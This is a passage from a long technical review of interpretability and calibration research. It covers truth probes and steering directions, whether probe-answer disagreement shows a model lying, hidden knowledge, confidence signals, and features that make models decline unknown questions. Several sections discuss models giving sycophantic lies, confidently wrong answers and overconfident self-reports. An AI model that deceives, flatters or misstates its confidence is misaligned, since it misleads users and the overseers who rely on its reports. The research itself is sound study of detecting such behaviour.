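$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if $D$ is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones, and steering raises the false-statement value to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.3, or about 0.85.

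| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
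| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations almost completely reversed the 13B model's labels for statements about Spanish vocabulary. This is good evidence that the model uses something general when it labels statements. Logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as this direction did, but their directions had much less effect in the 13B model, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe finds.

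Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate but lowered the effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26, which surprised Marks and Tegmark. One possible reason is that this model represents truth in opposite directions for the two comparisons, so averaging them cancels part of the shift. In the 70B model, where the two comparisons share a direction, the effect barely changed.

The direction in the bottom row of the table came from the non-factual control set, yet it also made false statements look true. Truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated for the Spanish statements (0.95), so plausibility may explain some of the truth directions' effect. It is unlikely to explain all of it, given the gap between 0.27 and 0.95 in the 70B model. The experiment also tests only one use, labelling statements on request.

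### The best direction for reading is not the best for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the gap between probes and steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared a whole range of directions between the two kinds:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})$$

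When $\lambda$ is very large, this is the difference of means. As $\lambda$ gets smaller, the probe corrects more for how activations vary within each class. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, this correction tilted the probe from (4, 0) to (5, −4). That improved classification, but adding (5, −4) to an activation would change the fame feature as well as the truth feature.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness on TruthfulQA and for sentiment on Yelp reviews. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. For steering, a stronger push usually has a larger effect, so they set each direction's strength to disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. With strengths matched this way, the best truth probe moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the plain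 difference did. Across ten layers of each model and both concepts, the best steering direction was either the same as the best probe or further towards the plain difference in 59 of 60 cases.

This is mostly because the best truth probes had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, so most of each push along them went in other directions. The researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probes without exceeding the limit on disturbance, and that was not enough to compensate.

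It is clearer that the gap exists than how large it is. When the probe and the steering prompt used the same wording, the best truth probe in Gemma steered 30% better than the plain difference, mainly because the plain difference was much weaker. A direction between the two still worked best. These results also measure changes in the model's preference, which do not necessarily change its answer.

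### General and specialised directions

Ying and colleagues tested whether a direction that works across many domains is also good for steering. They used Llama 3.1 8B and about 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how steering changed

$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

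Specialised directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small, equivalent to making the correct answer about 5% more likely or 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The changes were close to zero when the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. Steering therefore reinforced answers the model already preferred and did little to correct its mistakes.

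The general direction came from data that included sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues therefore suggest that the general direction mixes factual and sycophantic features, which puts it at a disadvantage in a test of factual knowledge. The general direction could also be a sum of specialised directions that a probe can read but the model never uses as a unit. In that case, the direction that best meets the uniformity condition would fail the condition of use, and the model would have several belief-like representations instead of one. Marks and Tegmark's result does not rule this out, because their directions came from narrow sets of facts and they tested how the model labels statements, not how it answers questions.

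### When steering has no effect

Some signals are easy to decode but don't seem to affect what the model does. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushing small models along a refusal direction changed their behaviour, but pushing them along a correctness direction had no comparable effect. Pushes towards "correct" and "incorrect" had similar effects, and the few answers that changed were mostly the same borderline ones in both cases. This makes sense, because a model needs the specific fact to answer correctly but can start a refusal without it.

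*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the effect of removing directions from Minerva 7B on 25 prompts where the model suppressed the true answer. Removing a truth probe's direction restored the true answer on none of the prompts, while removing the direction for the false word restored it on 11. The probe was 77% accurate, so it had found real information, but that information was not what kept the model giving the false answer.

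A failure to steer is weaker evidence than a success, because the model may store the same information in several places or the push may be too small. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that truth was perfectly decodable from a model that always answered falsely when dealing with a rival, and that steering produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at each strength. But the pushes in that test were at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation. The model's rate of truthful answers was also zero before steering, so the test could not have detected a push that made it less truthful.

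### When the probe and the answer disagree

In early work, probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers compared this to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of disagreement between probe and model. In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "deception" (the paper's quotation marks), the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, each does better on different questions.

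They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are old and small by current standards, on three sets of questions with two possible answers. The table gives the results for GPT-J.

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

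Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", but it also had many probe errors, and the model's own answers on it were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the results. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

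### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked a more precise question, which is whether a model's activations rank possible answers better than its outputs do. They define knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$ that a scoring method $S$ puts in the right order:

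$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a score from its activations has a higher average $K$ than every score from its outputs. Comparing answers to the same question also controls for how hard the question is.

The researchers took about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. If the correct answer never came up, they added it. They compared a linear probe with three output scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were as follows.

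| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

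The probe's average $K$ was 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

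These numbers are evidence of information that ordinary answers don't reveal, but the gap may be smaller than 40%. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to the same types of question, while the output scores had no training. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but they compared it with only three. Armstrong and colleagues found an apparent gap that mostly disappeared once they used a better output score.

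A probe could also have learned to favour likely answers, because the correct examples in the training data were the model's most likely answers and the wrong ones came from random sampling. But favouring likely answers would not explain the probe's success with answers the model never gave, since those were very unlikely.

Whether this counts as knowledge depends on the definition. *Beyond Questions* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on one, and it defines knowledge by what a model outputs. A correct answer that the probe ranks first but the model never gives may meet Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition, but it fails their use condition, at least for answering that question. Gekhman and colleagues did not check related facts, so they did not test the coherence condition.

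### Why disagreement does not show lying

To lie, a model has to treat a claim as false and assert it anyway. A disagreement between the probe and the model's answer does not establish this, because the probe may be wrong. On SciQ, the probe was right on 88.6% of questions and GPT-J on 84.1%. If their errors were independent, only the probe would be right on 14.1% of questions and only the model on 9.6%, so the probe would be wrong in about two in five disagreements.

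When the probe is right and the model is wrong, the cause may be something other than dishonesty. The model may have been unsure, the prompt may have been poor, or the answer may have come from a part of the computation that does not use the probe's direction. The Volvo case looks like a retrieval failure, since "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Liu and colleagues call confident disagreement between probe and model necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another.

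A stronger case that a model is lying would need a probe that holds up under the earlier controls, and an intervention showing that the model uses the probe's direction when it answers. The model should also give the right answer when it has no reason to give a false one. Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data come close to showing this, since they include the model's answer without any pressure. But the supposed expert may have changed what the model treats as true, in which case its answer under pressure was a mistake and not a lie.

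## How well do a model's confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones?

A probe needs access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give for commercial models. People without that access have to judge an answer from the model's outputs. Researchers mostly use four confidence signals from these outputs: the probability of the answer, the probability the model gives to "true" when shown the answer, the agreement among its answers when the question is repeated, and the confidence expressed in words.

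### Computing the four signals

On a multiple-choice question, the answer probability is the probability of the chosen letter. For an answer in free text, it is the product of the probabilities of its $N$ tokens, each given the question $x$ and the tokens before it. The logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Longer answers get lower probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Researchers often divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens, $N$, which gives this answer a per-token probability of 0.9. Even with this correction, a model may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each looks doubtful although they all mean the same thing.

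The second signal avoids this problem because it comes from asking the model whether an answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model a question and an answer it had produced, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. On short-answer questions, showing the model several of its other answers first also helped. A model's own wrong answers can be hard for it to identify because it gave them enough probability to generate them. The researchers found that answers from smaller models were easier to classify.

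Measuring agreement means asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and checking how often the answers match. This takes more compute than asking once, but it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

Verbal confidence is the easiest signal to collect, since the researcher only has to ask for a number. But the model produces "90%" the same way it produces any other text, and nothing forces the number to match a probability inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. This severely limits how well the scores can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and 90 of the 100 get the same maximum score. Even if the other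 ten are all wrong, the AUROC is only (60 × 10 + ½ × 60 × 30)/2,400, or 0.625.

### Agreement by meaning

To measure agreement among free-text answers, researchers have to decide which ones say the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. They used GPT-3.5 to judge this. Semantic entropy is then the entropy over the groups $c$:

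$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

The full version gets $P(c \mid x)$ by adding the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked which country has fado as its national music. Seven answers mean Portugal, two mean Spain and one means Italy. The semantic entropy is

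$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or 2.30. If the researcher counted wordings instead of meanings, ten differently worded answers would also give 2.30, even if they all meant Portugal.

If all ten answers are identical, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. This is true whether the answer is right or wrong, so a model that wrongly says all ten times that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon gets the same score as one that correctly names Portugal all ten times.

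Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The probe read only the model's final activation, which may not have been the best choice. The grouping of answers by meaning was sometimes too strict. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

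Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree detects guessing much better than it detects popular myths. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next, and they state that their method misses consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured this weakness on TruthfulQA's popular myths. With five answers per question, the average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

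### Correcting calibration with a temperature

Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct overconfident probabilities. It divides the scores $z$ that the model gives to the options by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_T(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 changes them to 0.57, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09.

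Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularised temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, after finding that modern image and text classifiers were overconfident. Researchers usually choose the temperature $T$ by minimising the average of $-\log p_T$ for the correct options on a separate set of labelled questions (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). Because $T$ is the only number to fit, there is little risk of overfitting.

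Dividing every score by the same positive number $T$ keeps the options in the same order, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. On yes-or-no questions, the ranking of questions by confidence doesn't change either. The confidence is $\sigma(|d|/T)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two scores, so a larger $|d|$ always gives a higher confidence. The AUROC on these questions therefore stays the same, while the ECE can fall substantially.

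With more than two options, temperature can slightly change how questions rank by their top probability. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, and another has 0.55, 0.43, 0.01 and 0.01. At $T$ = 2.5 the top probabilities become 0.37 and 0.43, so the second question now ranks above the first. This reordering uses no new information about which answers are right.

### What post-training does

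Kadavath and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that larger models did better. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. The researchers also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. These models appeared badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. This suggests that the training had mostly exaggerated the probabilities and left much of their information intact.

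*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU exam questions. It tested the post-trained versions both with plain prompts and with the chat format that marks user and assistant text. The table gives the ECE of the answer probabilities, calculated over all four options of each question.

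| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose in every model, but average ECE went from 0.06 to 0.22, and most of the increase came from post-training itself. Asking the models for their confidence didn't avoid the problem. When the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, average ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for P(True) and from 0.39 to 0.61 for a stated percentage. These values are high partly because three of the four options are wrong, so a model that states 90% for every option gets an ECE of 0.65.

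The model was also more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. P(True) was on average 16 percentage points higher and the stated percentage 18 points higher, even though the researchers had supplied every option and the model hadn't chosen most of these answers. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the average ECE by 0.10 for P(True) and 0.18 for the stated percentage.

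Further training can also improve verbal confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, whose stated confidences initially clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then trained the models to state, as their confidence, the observed accuracy of answers with that level of agreement.

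Training raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on school maths from 0.53 to 0.76 and cut its ECE from 0.75 to 0.04, with little change in accuracy. The gains were smaller on new subjects. After training on three sets of questions together, the model's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones, but its ECE on TruthfulQA worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. Training the model to state the raw level of agreement gave about the same AUROC but an ECE of 0.23 to 0.40 on familiar subjects, so agreement is itself an overconfident signal. Learning to rate single answers did not help the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, which Steyvers and colleagues take as a sign that the two tasks rely on separate routines.

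### Eleven models and a test of life expectancy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of verbal confidence in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, tested on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely across models and tasks.

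| Questions | GPT-4o: right / confidence | o3: right / confidence | Claude Sonnet 4: right / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 97% / 92% | 98% / 83% | 97% / 92% |
| Law school logic puzzles | 36% / 86% | 97% / 82% | 45% / 71% |
| Judging supplied answers | 52% / 76% | 52% / 54% | 52% / 96% |

For the last row, the researchers gave the model answers, about half of them deliberately false, and told it that the answers were its own. Claude Sonnet 4's 96% confidence in them is consistent with the ownership effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, although this study did not test the answers when attributed to someone else.

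The sixth set, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. The researchers give the model a person's sex and current age, and ask it to guess the person's age at death and state how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability. If the guess is $k$ and the margin is $r$, it is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the probability that the person survives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability of dying at age $i$ given survival to that age. Researchers can therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

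With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Five of the models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were chat models, which also had to give brief reasoning.

| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
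|---|---|---|
| True probability of being within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The reasoning and chat models guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage was in judging their guesses. Some of that advantage may come from memorised life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But it found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than any chat model's. The advantage also didn't hold on every task, as Claude Sonnet 4's results on the supplied answers show.

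### The hard-easy effect

The LifeEval results show overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect that psychologists first described in people. Michael and colleagues argue that it occurs because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less than accuracy does to changes in difficulty. On a line through the results for the smallest and largest margins, confidence rises by only 0.56 points for each point of true probability, and the two are equal at about 66%.

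Noise can produce this effect in a perfectly calibrated signal. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, with equal numbers of each, but misjudges the difficulty of a quarter of each. It gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of the questions that look easy right, and 45% of those that look hard. If it states these percentages as its confidence, its ECE is zero.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
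|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 45% = 67.5% | 90% |
| Hard | 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 75% = 52.5% | 30% |

The model looks overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones only because the researcher sorted the questions using information the model lacked.

This can't be the whole explanation for LifeEval, where the question states the margin. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as questions got harder. A slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, which is better described as a failure to adjust than as noise. The average slope was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models.

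The effect also makes a single overconfidence figure hard to interpret. With harder questions, the same models would probably have shown a gap larger than nine points, and with easier questions they might have been underconfident.

### Knowledge of one's own abilities, or a sense of difficulty?

A probe can predict errors just by detecting hard questions, and verbal confidence might do the same. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on a task that asks for the missing last word of a passage. They acknowledged that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general. As a partial check, they compared two similarly capable models trained on different text, and each was somewhat better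 at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this on a larger scale with 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before a model attempted a question, they asked it whether it could answer correctly and recorded "yes" or "no". The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming.

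On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said "yes". When two models disagreed, the "yes" almost always came from the model that said "yes" more often overall. On general-knowledge questions, the models' shared ranking of difficulty had a correlation of 0.59 with how hard the questions actually were for them. The correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models succeeded or failed, or nearly all gave the same confidence, so the ranking was weaker on the questions where it would have been most useful.

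Pairwise calibration tests for knowledge specific to each model. For each question, it subtracts model B's confidence (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no") from model A's, and model B's result (1 for right and 0 for wrong) from model A's. It then takes the rank correlation between these two differences across all questions. The correlation is positive if A tends to be right and B wrong when A's confidence is 1 and B's is 0. If both models only detect how hard a question is in general, differences in their confidence should do little to predict which of them will be right.

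The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on a set of olympiad-level maths problems, where 1 would be perfect. These small values mostly reflected differences in overall ability. For example, if model B always says "no" and is always wrong, the measure equals A's ordinary calibration. Among models of similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark except one set of maths problems, where the average was 0.072. There, the reasoning models were often solving the problem while deciding whether they could. The signal came mostly from pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, and was not statistically significant in pairs of the same kind.

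In a second test, they chose a representative model for each benchmark, asked it the same confidence question 20 times, and used its share of "yes" responses to predict whether it would be right. They compared this with the average of single responses from all the models, and with a simple classifier trained on surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as the number of hedging words. The table gives AUROCs.

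| Questions and model | Own confidence | All models' average | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Maths, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Exam questions, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Scientific code, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Olympiad maths, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
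| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did in six of the seven cases. The classifier had the benefit of labelled examples, but its results on law suggest that the reasoning text contained useful information missing from the final "yes" or "no".

These results apply only to yes-or-no statements of confidence. A "yes" doesn't distinguish 60% confidence from 95%, so two models that both say "yes" count as equally confident. The models are also asked before they have an answer, so the study doesn't test P(True) or semantic entropy. Some questions may have become ambiguous when the researchers removed the accompanying passages. The statistical model behind the shared ranking fit the maths and programming benchmarks poorly, so Moran and Whiting treat that part of the analysis as exploratory.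 The study is good evidence that a model's stated readiness to answer carries little information about its particular strengths, but it doesn't show whether the model has such information internally. The small own-model advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found suggests that it has some, at least after training.

### Medical questions and newer models

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100 in response to a second prompt.

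| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions, where accuracy was highest, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where it was lowest. The hard-easy effect would predict overconfidence in the hardest specialty, but the researchers did not control for the difficulty of individual questions.

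Some of the measured calibration error is also due to chance. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, the observed accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by about three points, and ECE includes that difference as miscalibration. The prompt also confusingly used the word "uncertainty" for a scale on which 100 meant certain. Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC, so the study shows how far stated confidence was from accuracy, but not how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

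Newer models are not consistently better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about physical situations, precise calculations, exact words in well-known texts, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, which measures accuracy as well as calibration. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Five models, including the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but scored 0.121 at high effort.

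*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests even newer models on questions about documents that either present the evidence clearly or bury it. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clear documents and slightly overconfident on the others. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 of its answers on the clear documents, averaging 98.5%, but only 83% were right. When the evidence was buried, it stated less than 90% confidence for only five of 123 answers. Four of those five were wrong, so low confidence was informative, but rejecting every answer below 90% would have caught only four of its 26 errors.

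## What happens inside a model asked about something it does not know?

A model that never learned where an obscure basketball player was born can still name a city, because "He was born in" is easy to continue. It can also say that it doesn't know. According to one influential account, assistants decline by default and answer when recognition of a familiar name suppresses that default.

### Features for familiar names

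Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $a_j(x)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features at any given token. An autoencoder learns these features without labels. The researchers needed labels only to identify which features respond to known and unknown names.

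To get the labels, they asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names, or the reverse for features that detect unknown names. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name and kept the top ones, which ruled out features that worked for only one type, such as cities. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

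These features came from the base model, but they also affected the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2B chat model decline to answer almost every time, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. Both changes were about twice the length of a typical activation, which is large enough to have side effects. Better evidence comes from editing the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, which sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

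The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. Some attention heads in later layers normally copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. But when the prompt asked whether the model was sure it knew a name, the model favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. A model can have a feature that detects unfamiliar names and still do badly when someone asks it directly whether it knows a name.

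### Declining as the default

These experiments don't show what the model does when neither feature is active. A circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, addressed this by tracing how features strengthen or suppress one another on individual prompts.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that are active on almost any message to the assistant switch this group on, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball" because features for known people and known answers suppressed the group.

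A rough formula, much simpler than the circuit, captures the idea. The model declines when

$$b + u - k > 0$$

Here $b$ is the assistant's starting tendency to decline, $u$ is how much an unfamiliar name raises that tendency, and $k$ is how much a familiar name lowers it. If declining is the default, $b$ is positive, and the model answers only when $k$ is large enough.

The researchers tested this by changing how active the features were. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes made its replies suggest uncertainty, but strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline that question. The interventions also generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an effect. The circuit is probably only part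 of the mechanism, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of prompts.

The default seems to come from post-training. Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". Training on text rewards guessing, so $b$ would be negative in a base model, and post-training would raise it.

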